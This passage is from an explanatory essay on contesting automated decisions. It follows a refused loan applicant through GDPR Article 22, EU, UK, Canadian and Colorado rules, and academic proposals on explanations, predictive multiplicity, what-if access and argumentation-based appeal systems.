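The bank then has to choose a reviewer. Under the authorities' guidelines, the reviewer should have the power and ability to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data, including anything the applicant has added. The guidelines do not require the reviewer to be independent of the original decision, so the manager who set the threshold could review her case. The bank must also decide whether the reviewer should see the score before forming a view, since people tend to follow scores.

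Article 22 sets no deadline, but the GDPR's general rules on requests apply. The bank must tell her what action it has taken within a month, or within three if the request is complex, and it may not normally charge her. The rules set no time limit for her objection, so she might contest the refusal two years later, after the bank has replaced the model. They also do not require the bank to hold its offer open during the review. If she needs the loan to buy a particular house, she may win her challenge after someone else has bought it.

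Finally, if the reviewer agrees with her, Article 22 does not specify whether the bank must approve the loan, run the model again with corrected data, or invite her to submit a new application. It also does not expressly require the bank to give reasons if the reviewer confirms the refusal. She can complain to a data protection authority or go to court, but either would mainly consider whether the bank complied with the GDPR, which it might have done even if she would have repaid the loan.

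### What the applicant can find out

The applicant would be in a stronger position if she knew how the bank reached its decision. The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that the customer was not creditworthy enough. The customer asked the agency to explain the assessment.

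The court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data, concisely and in a form the customer could understand. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to show how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the agency believed that the information contained trade secrets, it had to give the information to the authority or court, which would weigh both sides' interests. The court linked the right to an explanation with the right to contest, because people cannot effectively challenge a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025, when it gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

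The value of such an explanation to our applicant depends on whether the bank recorded her debts correctly. Suppose the bank recorded debts of €14,000 and tells her that she would have scored 0.81 with debts of €9,000. If she really owes €8,500, she has good evidence that the refusal was wrong. If she owes €14,000, she can use the explanation to qualify next time, but it gives her no reason to contest this refusal. She also has to ask for the explanation. Although the software refused her application in seconds, she will have waited two months for an answer if the bank takes a month to explain and another month to respond to her challenge.

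### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for GDPR breaches, including a violation of Article 22. This would be the second-largest GDPR fine yet, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The case began in France, where a human rights association complained on behalf of 171 drivers. The Dutch authority took it over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

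The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the Dutch data protection authority's findings about incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when customers rated the drivers too low, and permanently deactivated the accounts of drivers whose ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked. The authority found that Uber had violated the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about its use of them. Uber has stopped the violations but appealed, and no court has yet made a final ruling.

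The case does not settle how much human involvement is enough. The French regulator CNIL attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations (*Automated decisions*, 2026). A company whose staff glance at each decision would be a harder case. Sterling reports that Uber maintains its policies include human reviews.

Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that "these decisions should first have been reviewed by a human". Verdier was describing oversight rather than contestation. Both might have helped the drivers, but the fine does not compensate them. The French regulator received the complaint in 2020, so a driver who relied on the authorities would have waited about six years for this decision.

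### Precise rules and open standards

Much of the bank's difficulty comes from the kind of law Article 22 is. Kaminski and Urban give an existing law as an example of each of their four archetypes. The two "contestation" archetypes provide only a procedure, while the two "substantive" archetypes also provide substantive rights.

| Type | Example | What the law settles in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Contestation rule | US procedure for removing material that infringes copyright from websites | The steps each side must take |
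| Contestation standard | Article 22 of the GDPR | That a person may contest, with few details |
| Substantive rule | US Fair Credit Billing Act | The steps, and the billing errors a cardholder can dispute |
| Substantive standard | EU "right to be forgotten" in search results | A broad test for when a person should succeed |

The Fair Credit Billing Act sets out the dispute process in enough detail that an employee who receives a dispute letter knows what to do with it. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and no more than 90 days. In the meantime, the company may not try to collect the disputed amount.

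Similar rules for our bank could set time limits and name a reviewer, but the grounds for contesting a decision would be harder to write. Records usually show whether a cardholder bought a refrigerator, but they can't show whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan she never received. Another advantage of a broad standard is that it can apply to lenders, employers and welfare offices, though each then has to design its own procedure.

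In *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation*, Emre Bayamlıoğlu reads the right as a guarantee of due process that has "concrete transparency implications", so that what a person needs to know to contest a decision helps determine what the decision maker must disclose. An earlier article by Bayamlıoğlu, *Contesting Automated Decisions* (2018), identifies four things that need to be transparent: the data used as input, the norms built into the system, the context and further implications of the decision, and the people or organisations accountable for it.

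Our applicant would therefore need to know which debts the bank counted, how it weighs debt against income and why it lends only above 0.80. She would also need to know whether other lenders will see the refusal, and whether the bank or a credit agency must answer her. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* helps her find out which debts the bank counted and how it used them, but an explanation of how the model treats debt need not justify the threshold. The GDPR also requires disclosure of a decision's "envisaged consequences", which may include effects such as other lenders seeing the refusal. Under *SCHUFA*, she can pursue the agency as well as the bank, but she may not know which of them can give her what she wants.

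### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also have let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. An early draft by the Council, which represents the member states, dropped this change. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the omission.

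Part of the change returned in a compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) prepared in May. The text restores the wording of a right, but its preamble still allows a decision maker to automate a decision under the contract exception even if a person could have taken it. The preamble adds that the decision maker should choose the less intrusive of equally effective automated methods. This would remove much of our bank's uncertainty about whether automation is "necessary". It would not help with the applicant's letter, because the text repeats the three safeguards without specifying grounds, a reviewer or a remedy.

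Parliament is working on its own version. A joint draft report by two of its committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). In early October, Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reported that the camps in Parliament were still far apart on the package. The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and must now negotiate with Parliament. As of December 2026, the original Article 22 still applies.

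### The EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it could help an applicant whose loan officer relied on a score. But it grants only an explanation, so she would need another legal basis to contest the refusal.

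It is also unclear whether she can use Article 86 yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. In June 2026 Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone the obligations for high-risk systems (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The Council gave its final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Commission had proposed a delay until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

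Article 86 is in a different chapter from these obligations, so its start date may not have moved. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the Commission's proposal also delayed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that the right has no practical effect until those rules apply.

### The United Kingdom and Canada

The United Kingdom has made it easier for organisations to use automated decisions. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Rijo explains that organisations may now make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data. Our bank would no longer have to show that automation was necessary for a contract, but it would have to tell the applicant about the decision and let her make representations, obtain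 human intervention and contest the refusal.

The new articles define a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". In judging this, the bank must consider how far it reached the decision by profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations that add detail on human involvement and the safeguards. The earlier British law was more precise about deadlines. For solely automated decisions that a law required or authorised, it gave people one month to request reconsideration or a new decision, and normally gave the organisation one month to respond. The new articles don't set these deadlines.

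Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making governs federal departments, not private companies such as banks. Before using a system, a department must complete an assessment that assigns the system one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. Departments must also explain their decisions and tell people about any ways to challenge them.

This arrangement is more specific than Article 22 about when a human must make the decision, but it relies on existing appeals. If a department refuses someone a benefit, that person may be able to appeal to a tribunal with its own deadlines, powers and case law. The duty to tell people about available appeals does not create an appeal body for decisions that lack one.

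### Colorado

An AI law that Colorado passed in 2024 included a right to appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The state is now writing detailed rules for a newer law, the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act, and published an interim draft on 6 October 2026. California's rules on automated decision-making technology will apply from January 2027.

Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas, filed a comment on the Colorado draft and describes it in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. Thornhill argues that telling a rejected job applicant that the employer considered "employment information" does not help the applicant. If the employer instead disclosed that it had found four months of relevant experience and required twelve, the applicant could dispute the record, how the employer applied the requirement, or its conclusion.

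In the comment, Thornhill also proposes several safeguards that Article 22 does not settle. Reviewers should have authority to change a decision, people should be protected from avoidable harm while they wait, and organisations should record at the time what their human decision makers actually considered. For our applicant, this might mean that the bank kept its loan offer open during the review and could later show whether anyone had read her letter. Thornhill does not claim that Colorado law already requires all of these safeguards.

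## What evidence is enough to overturn a decision

Article 22 lets the loan applicant contest her refusal but does not specify what she must show to win. Freiesleben and colleagues try to fill this gap with a formal account in which the bank must follow its own principles of lending to people who will repay and accepting a fixed risk of error.

### What makes a refusal wrong

Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would default. The normatively correct decision is to approve her if y = 1 and refuse her if y = 0. The bank cannot see y, so it relies on her features, x. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with those features repays, and let τ be the bank's threshold, 0.80. The epistemically correct decision is to approve her if p(x) > τ and refuse her otherwise.

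The bank does not know p(x) either. It has a model's estimate, p̂, and a record of her features, x̃, which may contain mistakes, so it approves if p̂(x̃) > τ. Her p̂(x̃) is 0.73, so the bank refuses.

If the true probability of repayment for someone like her is 0.85, the refusal is epistemically wrong. It may still be normatively right, because 15 in 100 such people default and she may be one of them. If the true probability is 0.73, the refusal is epistemically right, even though 73 in 100 people like her would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of contestability, from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest.

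| Level | What the applicant can establish |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank misjudged whether she would repay |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true features do not warrant a refusal at the bank's threshold |
| Somewhere contestability | The model leads to a wrong decision for some set of features close to hers |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some set of features close to hers |

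If the applicant's record is accurate, an epistemically wrong decision about her implies a wrong decision in some case close to hers, which requires a wrong estimate. The reverse does not follow, because almost every model makes mistakes somewhere. The bank could admit to an error in a case close to hers and still be right to refuse her.

### Why explanations of the model fall short

Many scholars expect explanations to help people contest decisions. An applicant would compare the explanation with common sense, and a conflict between the two would reveal that the model is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three explanation methods, generously assuming that the common-sense rule is correct in each case.

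Counterfactual explanations can clash with the rule that very similar people should get the same decision. In one example, a decision tree, a model that sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions, was trained on German records of 1,000 borrowers. It refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. This shows that one of the two decisions is wrong, but not which one. Perhaps the tree should have approved the smaller loan or refused the larger one.

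An artificial example shows how the refusal can be right. Suppose a lender approves applicants only if a model estimates their probability of repayment at more than 0.5. Each person has a single feature x between 0 and 1, and their true probability of repayment is x. The model's estimate is 2x for people below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for everyone else. An applicant at x = 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused, while someone at x = 0.26 gets 0.52 and is approved. (Freiesleben and colleagues use x = 0.25, but that gives an estimate of exactly 0.5, so the lender would still refuse.) The applicant can fairly complain that the lender approved someone almost identical to her, but the lender should have refused them both, because their true probabilities of repayment are 0.20 and 0.26.

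LIME, a second method, slightly varies the applicant's features, records how the model's output changes, and fits a linear formula to the results. The weights indicate whether each feature raises or lowers the score for people like her. For the same German applicant, the amount requested had a positive weight of 0.0614, so asking for a larger loan seemed to help. This contradicts the common-sense rule that larger loans are harder to repay.

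Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if the formula fits the model closely enough, such a clash means the model's estimate is inaccurate somewhere nearby. The decision may still be right. In the artificial example, the model's estimate falls as x rises from 0.5 to 0.7, while the true probability rises. But both stay above 0.5, so the lender is right to approve everyone in that range.

The third method, Anchors, looks for conditions under which the model almost always gives the same decision. A simpler decision tree refused all 83 training applicants who had certain checking-account statuses and wanted loans longer than 31.5 months. Suppose a sound rule requires approval for anyone with a certain savings status and a loan longer than 31 months. Under that rule, the tree was wrong to refuse the ten training applicants who met both sets of conditions.

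The argument that this cannot settle an individual case is less convincing. In Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample, the rule does not cover the person contesting the decision. If a correct rule does cover her and requires approval, the refusal is wrong, and she can show this with the rule and the refusal letter, without Anchors. But few such rules hold without exception. A high salary, for instance, may not justify a loan to someone with large debts.

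The German data illustrate the three clashes but don't show how often they occur in practice. The more complex tree correctly classified about 68 per cent of test cases, whereas approving everyone would have been correct in about 70 per cent.

Court cases give some indirect support to the view that explanations are not enough. In Stewart's collection of disputes, claimants who obtained evidence about the system did about equally well whether the organisation had explained its decision in detail or not at all. All four claimants who had a detailed explanation but no such evidence lost. These numbers are small, and a single researcher coded the cases.

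### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues think one kind of evidence that can justify a reversal is predictive multiplicity, in which equally good models give different predictions for the same person. Anyone who trains a model makes many choices, some of them arbitrary, such as the seed for a random number generator. A different seed can produce a model that is just as accurate overall but treats some individuals differently. Researchers call a collection of such models a Rashomon set, after the 1950 film in which several people give conflicting accounts of a crime. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that a person rejected by one model may have grounds to question the decision if an equally accurate model would approve them.

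Suppose the bank trains 100 models in the same way, and 70 would refuse our applicant while 30 would approve her. If refusal is epistemically correct, 30 models are wrong about her, and if approval is correct, 70 are, so a model drawn at random has at least a 0.30 probability of being wrong. In general, this lower bound is the smaller of the two shares, so it cannot exceed 0.50.

The bound of 0.30 applies to a randomly drawn model, which might err by approving her. It does not give the probability that the bank was wrong to refuse her, which is the probability that she should have been approved. Most of the models reject her, so a majority vote would also go against her. An applicant whom 70 models approve and 30 reject has the same bound, but few people would want the bank to withdraw that applicant's loan. A 70–30 split therefore seems a good reason to review a refusal but a weak reason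 to reverse it. The case for reversal is stronger near an even split, where a randomly drawn model is almost as likely to approve the applicant as to reject her.

The split also doesn't show how far apart the models' estimates are. The 100 estimates might all lie between 0.78 and 0.82 or range from 0.40 to 0.95. If they are close together, she is a borderline case in every model. But if they are far apart, the bank has learned little about people like her, and a reviewer with more facts might help a great deal. The bank should tell her the range of estimates as well as the split.

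Small sets of models also tend to understate disagreement. Suppose 70 per cent of all the models the bank could train would refuse her, but it trains only two. There is a 58 per cent chance that they agree, which gives a bound of 0, and a 42 per cent chance that they disagree, which gives 0.50. The bound therefore averages 0.21, compared with 0.30 for the full set.

Researchers also disagree about which models belong in the set. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses the more common definition, which includes every model of a chosen type whose error is within a fixed tolerance of a reference model's. Freiesleben and colleagues instead require the models to come from the same selection process, so they all reflect the developers' knowledge of lending. This is sensible, but it gives the bank some control over the result, because a bank that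 fixes every setting and the random seed in advance will find no rival models. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend drawing the models at random and without regard to the applicant's features, but someone outside the bank would have to check that it had done so.

Many people who contest a decision may find no disagreement among similarly accurate models. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to help assess whether prisoners will reoffend. They built 78 alternative models of similar accuracy. For nearly 70 per cent of the people in their test data, all 78 made the same prediction, even though the models weighed the features quite differently. Most disagreements concerned people close to the threshold. Other studies have often found more disagreement,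 and Singh and Castillo suggest the extra constraints on their models may partly explain the difference.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. They call this a "built-in appeal", since the prisoner benefits from the models' disagreement without having to ask. They tested the policy on 1,881 people released in 2019. It wrongly classed 27.8 per cent of those who did not reoffend as likely reoffenders, compared with 43.0 per cent for single models of a similar kind. But it missed 31.1 per cent of those who did reoffend, compared with 17.0 per cent for the single models. A bank could similarly approve any applicant whom at least one model approves, and accept more defaults. Singh and Castillo justify their policy by the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused, which a lender has less reason to follow.

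A more modest response is to send cases on which the models disagree to a human reviewer, as *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) suggests for medical predictions. The paper also cites Creel and Hellman's argument that isolated arbitrary decisions are not wrong in themselves, unless the person affected has some other right to consistent treatment. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) points out that relying on a single model may still be unfair if organisations use it repeatedly and at scale. If every lender in a city bought the same model, our applicant could be refused everywhere because of one arbitrary choice.

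### Errors in the record

The bank may also have the wrong information about her. Her employment status may be out of date, her credit history may list a debt twice, or a court judgment in her file may belong to someone else with the same name. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want the bank to show her the data it used and give her what-if access. With this access, she could run the model on a limited number of inputs she chooses.

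Suppose the bank recorded debts of €14,000, but she can prove that she owes €8,500. She enters the correct figure and the score rises from 0.73 to 0.82. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the refusal is then epistemically wrong, if we assume that the model itself gives correct decisions. This assumption is strong and hard to reconcile with the argument from multiplicity, but the bank can hardly reject it, since it relied on the same model to refuse her. If the model is sound, she qualifies for the loan, and if it isn't, the bank had no good basis for its decision. This makes a corrected record the most persuasive of the three kinds of evidence.

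Huang and Grote point out that a counterfactual explanation would reveal such an error only by luck, because the bank might tell her about a feature it had recorded correctly.

Stewart's version of what-if access, "counterfactual interrogation", is more detailed. People would have 30 days after an adverse decision to request access, and the organisation would have to run their queries on the version of the model that made the decision. They would see scores, percentiles and confidence intervals, but not the model's inner workings. Stewart imagines a 58-year-old job applicant, Maria, who scores 0.42 when the employer requires 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 in a query, her score rises to 0.71.

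Maria would then have grounds for an appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference. Stewart also suggests allowing an appeal if a change that should not matter moves a person by more than 15 percentile points, even if the decision stays the same. None of these results would reverse a decision automatically. Maria's query differs from our applicant's because 1991 is her real graduation year. She has shown that the model responds to a sign of her age, but not that it used false data, so she also needs a rule against judging applicants by age.

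### Facts outside the model

Even if the bank's record is accurate, it may lack a relevant fact. Suppose our applicant has a short credit history because she moved to the country two years ago, but she repaid loans abroad for the previous ten years without missing a payment. The model has no feature for foreign repayment history. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence if taking them into account would change the epistemically correct decision. Their definition should compare the decision based on X alone with the decision based on X and the extra evidence E. As printed, it mistakenly uses E in both, so the two decisions could never differ.

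The argument for considering E rests on the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out in 1947. Under this principle, people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. For example, a professor who suspects a student of cheating should look at the student's earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues add a theorem that using E as well as X never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions, provided the decision maker has the best possible model for each set of features.

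This is true in general for a threshold of 0.5, but not for our bank, which uses 0.80. Suppose 100 applicants look alike to the bank, and 82 of them would repay. The bank approves them all and makes 18 mistakes. New evidence then divides them into two groups of 50. In the first group 45 would repay (90 per cent), and in the second 37 would (74 per cent). The bank now approves only the first group, so it wrongly approves 5 people and wrongly refuses 37, a total of 42 mistakes.

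Weighting mistakes by their cost repairs the theorem. A threshold of 0.80 makes sense if a default costs the bank four times as much as turning away a good borrower. On that scale, the cost of the bank's mistakes falls from 72 to 57. More evidence therefore serves the bank's aims, but in this example it also leads the bank to turn away 37 people who would have repaid.

In practice, the bank has no model that includes E. It may never have collected data on foreign loans, so its reviewer cannot calculate how much ten years of repayments should add to 0.73. The applicant has to argue for how much they should count, and the two sides may end up negotiating. Applicants will also tend to submit only evidence that helps them, whereas the theorem assumes that the bank knows E for everyone. A reviewer who doesn't allow for this selective evidence will approve too many loans. Freiesleben and colleagues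 think decision makers have most reason to consider such evidence when the model performs poorly or is uncertain about the person.

Overruling evidence is often the closest an applicant can get to showing that she would have repaid a loan, but sometimes none exists. A bank might refuse someone with hopeless finances who wins the lottery a month later and would have repaid in full. The refusal would be normatively wrong, but nobody could have shown that when the bank made the decision.

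### Choosing what to ask the model

Huang and Grote start from the ways a decision can go wrong, which include errors in data or computation, discrimination, and patterns that do not apply to a particular person. Their vegan patient with thalassemia is an example of the last, and his diagnosis is what Freiesleben and colleagues would call overruling evidence. A counterfactual explanation can show him that the prediction depended on his diet. If he knows enough about iron and fatigue, he will then see why his diagnosis matters. An explanation can thus help someone find the evidence they need, even if the explanation alone is not enough to overturn the decision.

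In a discrimination case, a counterfactual explanation may be enough by itself. It could show that an employer's model would have offered a candidate an interview if he had been white. If the law forbids using race, it would not matter that race improved the model's predictions. Freiesleben and colleagues exclude such ethical grounds, so their case against explanation methods applies only to mistaken beliefs about a person.

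The candidate still has to get the right counterfactual, and many can be true at once. Huang and Grote give the example of Kenji, whom an employer would have hired if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. The employer would probably prefer to tell him about the experience. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on either counterfactual, even if the extra year is the smaller change.

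Discrimination is harder to detect when it depends on a combination of features. A model might still reject a woman of colour if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. With one alternative value for each feature, there are 7 combinations to test for three features and 1,023 for ten.

Huang and Grote therefore propose a "multi-shot" approach, in which people can test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. The limit makes it harder to reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. People could use their queries to test their most plausible suspicions first, or spread them across different kinds of features. A case worker who has seen similar disputes could advise them, and the organisation could publish the features that matter most on average.

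Huang and Grote do not test this proposal or say how many queries people would need. Stewart expects standard checks for protected characteristics to use 10 to 15 of the 50 queries in that proposal. If each feature has one alternative value, 15 queries would cover every combination of changes to four features.

Evidence too weak to overturn a decision may still meet Huang and Grote's lower standard for triggering a review. If a lender rejects an applicant but would have approved her for a slightly larger loan, it has not necessarily made a mistake about her, but she has good reason to ask for a review. The lender could require less evidence to open a review than to reverse a decision, and it would need to publish both standards.

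### If the bank would rather not know

Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the bank wants to make correct decisions. Because it wants reliable borrowers, the bank then shares an interest in correcting a mistaken refusal with an applicant who would repay. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial, as Huang and Grote assume, and leave open who should provide the evidence and who should mediate.

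A bank that wants good borrowers can still be unwilling to look for them among the people it has refused. Suppose a review costs €150 and the bank earns €400 from each borrower who repays. Even if its reviewers never made a mistake, reviews would pay for themselves only if more than three in eight led to a good loan. The bank also never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the money it loses by refusing good borrowers does not appear in its accounts. And if it admits that its model was wrong about one person, others may demand reviews too.

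The bank also controls most of the evidence. It keeps the records, trains the rival models and runs the what-if queries. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a credit agency gave a customer information that suggested she had very good credit, even though she had lost a phone contract because of the agency's assessment. An expert appointed by the Austrian court recommended giving her a list of scores that the agency had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account.

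Freiesleben and colleagues recognise that their proposals could be expensive, because the bank would have to train many models that all meet its fairness standards and pay staff to consider new evidence. They reply that without such evidence the right to contest may become meaningless, and that an organisation unable to support contestation should perhaps not automate the decision. This argument is more persuasive for a large bank than for a small lender that buys its scores. But showing applicants their records is cheap, and what-if access requires no new models, so a lender could provide both before it tried to measure multiplicity.

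The most sensitive information is often the least useful to an applicant, which weakens the trade secrecy objection. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that even a model's source code, weights and training data would not give people knowledge they could act on. Our applicant needs her own record, the scores for a few alternative inputs, and perhaps the split among rival models. A few scores reveal little about the model, but many applicants could pool theirs to learn more about it, which is another reason to limit queries.

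### Does the GDPR already grant this evidence?

According to Freiesleben and colleagues, people in the EU arguably already have a right to all of this evidence. Their case is strongest for errors in the record. The Court of Justice of the EU has held that the right of access must enable people to check that their personal data are correct, so our applicant can find out that the bank recorded €14,000 and make it change the figure. It is less clear whether the bank must also let her see how the correction affects her score.

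Freiesleben and colleagues rely on the right to express one's point of view to let people present overruling evidence. The right should allow a loan applicant to tell the bank about her loans abroad, but it does not specify how much weight the bank must give them.

The argument for what-if access relies on a broad reading of the right to an explanation. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a Court of Justice of the EU press release on an Austrian case, lends it some support by repeating the court's suggestion about showing the effect of different data. But a bank could comply by choosing the variations itself, so the person affected would still have no right to query the model.

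The claim is weakest for predictive multiplicity. Freiesleben and colleagues cite Recital 71, which calls for measures to minimise the risk of errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes the objection that a recital is not binding, although the Court of Justice did use this one to interpret the right of access. The court also requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" to a person's data, but the bank applied only one model to our applicant. It could argue that the 99 others played no part in her refusal, and that the GDPR does not require it to train them.

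## Contesting by argument: systems that exchange reasons with people

An applicant with good evidence still needs someone to hear and answer it. Some computer scientists propose software that gives reasons for a decision, accepts reasons against it, and works out which side has the better case. To use it, the bank must put its reasons into a form the software can process, and someone must decide how much each reason counts.

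### Checking a decision against written rules

*Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) proposes that every contestable system should come with a "compliance contract", a precise statement of the rules it must follow. When someone contests a decision, a program checks whether the system followed those rules in that case.

One example is Lufthansa, whose automated fares rose by up to 30 per cent after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. The German competition authority cleared Lufthansa but rejected the excuse that an algorithm had set the prices. To write a compliance contract, an airline's lawyers and developers would list the relevant laws, interpret them as concrete rules, and translate the rules into a formal language. They would then discuss the draft with other staff and, where possible, with customers and regulators. One rule might require the airline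 to sell all its cheaper seats before offering more expensive ones. Another might define "comparable to previous years' prices" as within 30 per cent of the average for the same type of seat, route and day over the previous five years.

To check these rules later, the airline must record when each type of seat sold out, what it charged, and which version of the algorithm was running. If the records are missing, it can rerun the decision under monitoring, which may still reveal some violations.

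The hardest part is the interpretation. A passenger who thinks 30 per cent is too much cannot argue this under the contract, and the example rule would permit a rise as large as the one that prompted the complaints. Aler Tubella and colleagues add that if a regulator accepts the contract, proof that the airline followed it is enough to dismiss a complaint. Our loan applicant would have a similar problem. If the bank's contract required debt figures less than three months old, the program would detect the use of an older one, but it would not detect that the bank had misjudged her while following every rule. Aler Tubella and colleagues expect their method to work best where the regulations are clear and mostly concern the system's own behaviour.

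*A Framework to Contest and Justify Algorithmic Decisions* (Henin and Le Métayer, 2021) presents Algocate, an interactive tool that produces evidence for and against a decision by referring to norms, such as a lender's policies. Freiesleben and colleagues think the idea is sound but hard to put into practice, because the tool needs a complete logical statement of the norms and a ranking of the arguments by strength.

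Our bank would find both requirements difficult to meet. It uses a model partly because nobody can write down everything that makes a borrower reliable. It would also have to decide in advance whether ten years of repayments abroad outweigh a short credit history at home, which is the question the applicant wants to argue about. She could still use an incomplete list of norms to show that the bank broke one of them, but the bank could not use it to show that a refusal was justified, because the list might omit a norm that counts in her favour.

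### An appeal as a dialogue

In *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025), the organisation and the decision subject take turns to present arguments. Suppose a bank refuses someone a youth loan:

1. The bank asserts that it should reject the application. This is a supposition, the weakest kind of argument, and the applicant can challenge it simply by asserting the opposite.
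2. The bank must now give a reason. It replies that she is over 18.
3. She answers that people under 25 can also apply if they are unemployed. This argument is stronger, because the loan conditions include that exception.
4. The bank points out that her identity card gives her age as 26. This argument rests on a recorded fact, which makes it the strongest kind.

She can still win by showing that the bank misread the card. Otherwise she has no stronger argument, and the appeal fails. If the bank runs out of arguments first, she wins. The dialogue's rules can also specify in advance what the bank must do if she wins, which Article 22 leaves open.

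An applicant could also argue that the bank approved someone just like her, that it applied the wrong norm, or that the decision is unfair. Dignum and colleagues mention a prototype that arbitrates such dialogues automatically. An organisation using such an arbitrator would have to set a strict list of accepted arguments and evidence. Dignum and colleagues suggest that people should be able to contest this list too, but the arbitrator could hardly settle that dispute, because it relies on the list to make its rulings.

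Whether an argument based on a supposition is stronger than one based on a recorded fact depends on the context. A loan condition may settle which of the two is stronger, but often no such condition exists. An alternative is to give each argument a number for its strength.

### Computing the strength of a claim

Computational argumentation is a branch of AI that represents a dispute as a network of arguments that attack or support one another, and uses a fixed rule to determine which conclusions stand. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* that it suits the four things they think contestation requires: an explanation, grounds for the challenge, a way for the two sides to interact, and a means of redress.

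Leofante and colleagues imagine a lender that approves only people in continuous employment, which it defines as having a job and no career breaks. It refuses an applicant who took parental leave. She can object that the rule penalises parents if she sees all of it, but she has little to argue with if she learns only that her career breaks counted against her. Redress would then mean adding an exception for parental leave, which would also help later applicants. They acknowledge that researchers have mostly solved parts of the problem separately, and that a complete system would take considerable engineering.

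Many of these systems use a rule called DF-QuAD. Every argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1, and its final strength also depends on the arguments for and against it. DF-QuAD first combines all the attacks on a claim into one number:

combined attack = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the strengths of the individual attacks. It combines the supports in the same way. If the claim has base score b, combined support s and combined attack a, its final strength is:

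- b + (1 − b)(s − a) if support is at least as strong as attack
- b − b(a − s) if attack is stronger

Suppose the claim is that the bank should lend to our applicant, and its base score is a neutral 0.5. Her repayments abroad support it with strength 0.8, and her short credit history attacks it with strength 0.6. The claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60. If the system accepts claims above 0.5, she gets the loan. (This line is separate from the bank's lending threshold of 0.80.)

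The bank now adds that her debts are too high, an attack of strength 0.7. The combined attack becomes 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.88, which exceeds her support of 0.8. The claim's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.46, so she loses.

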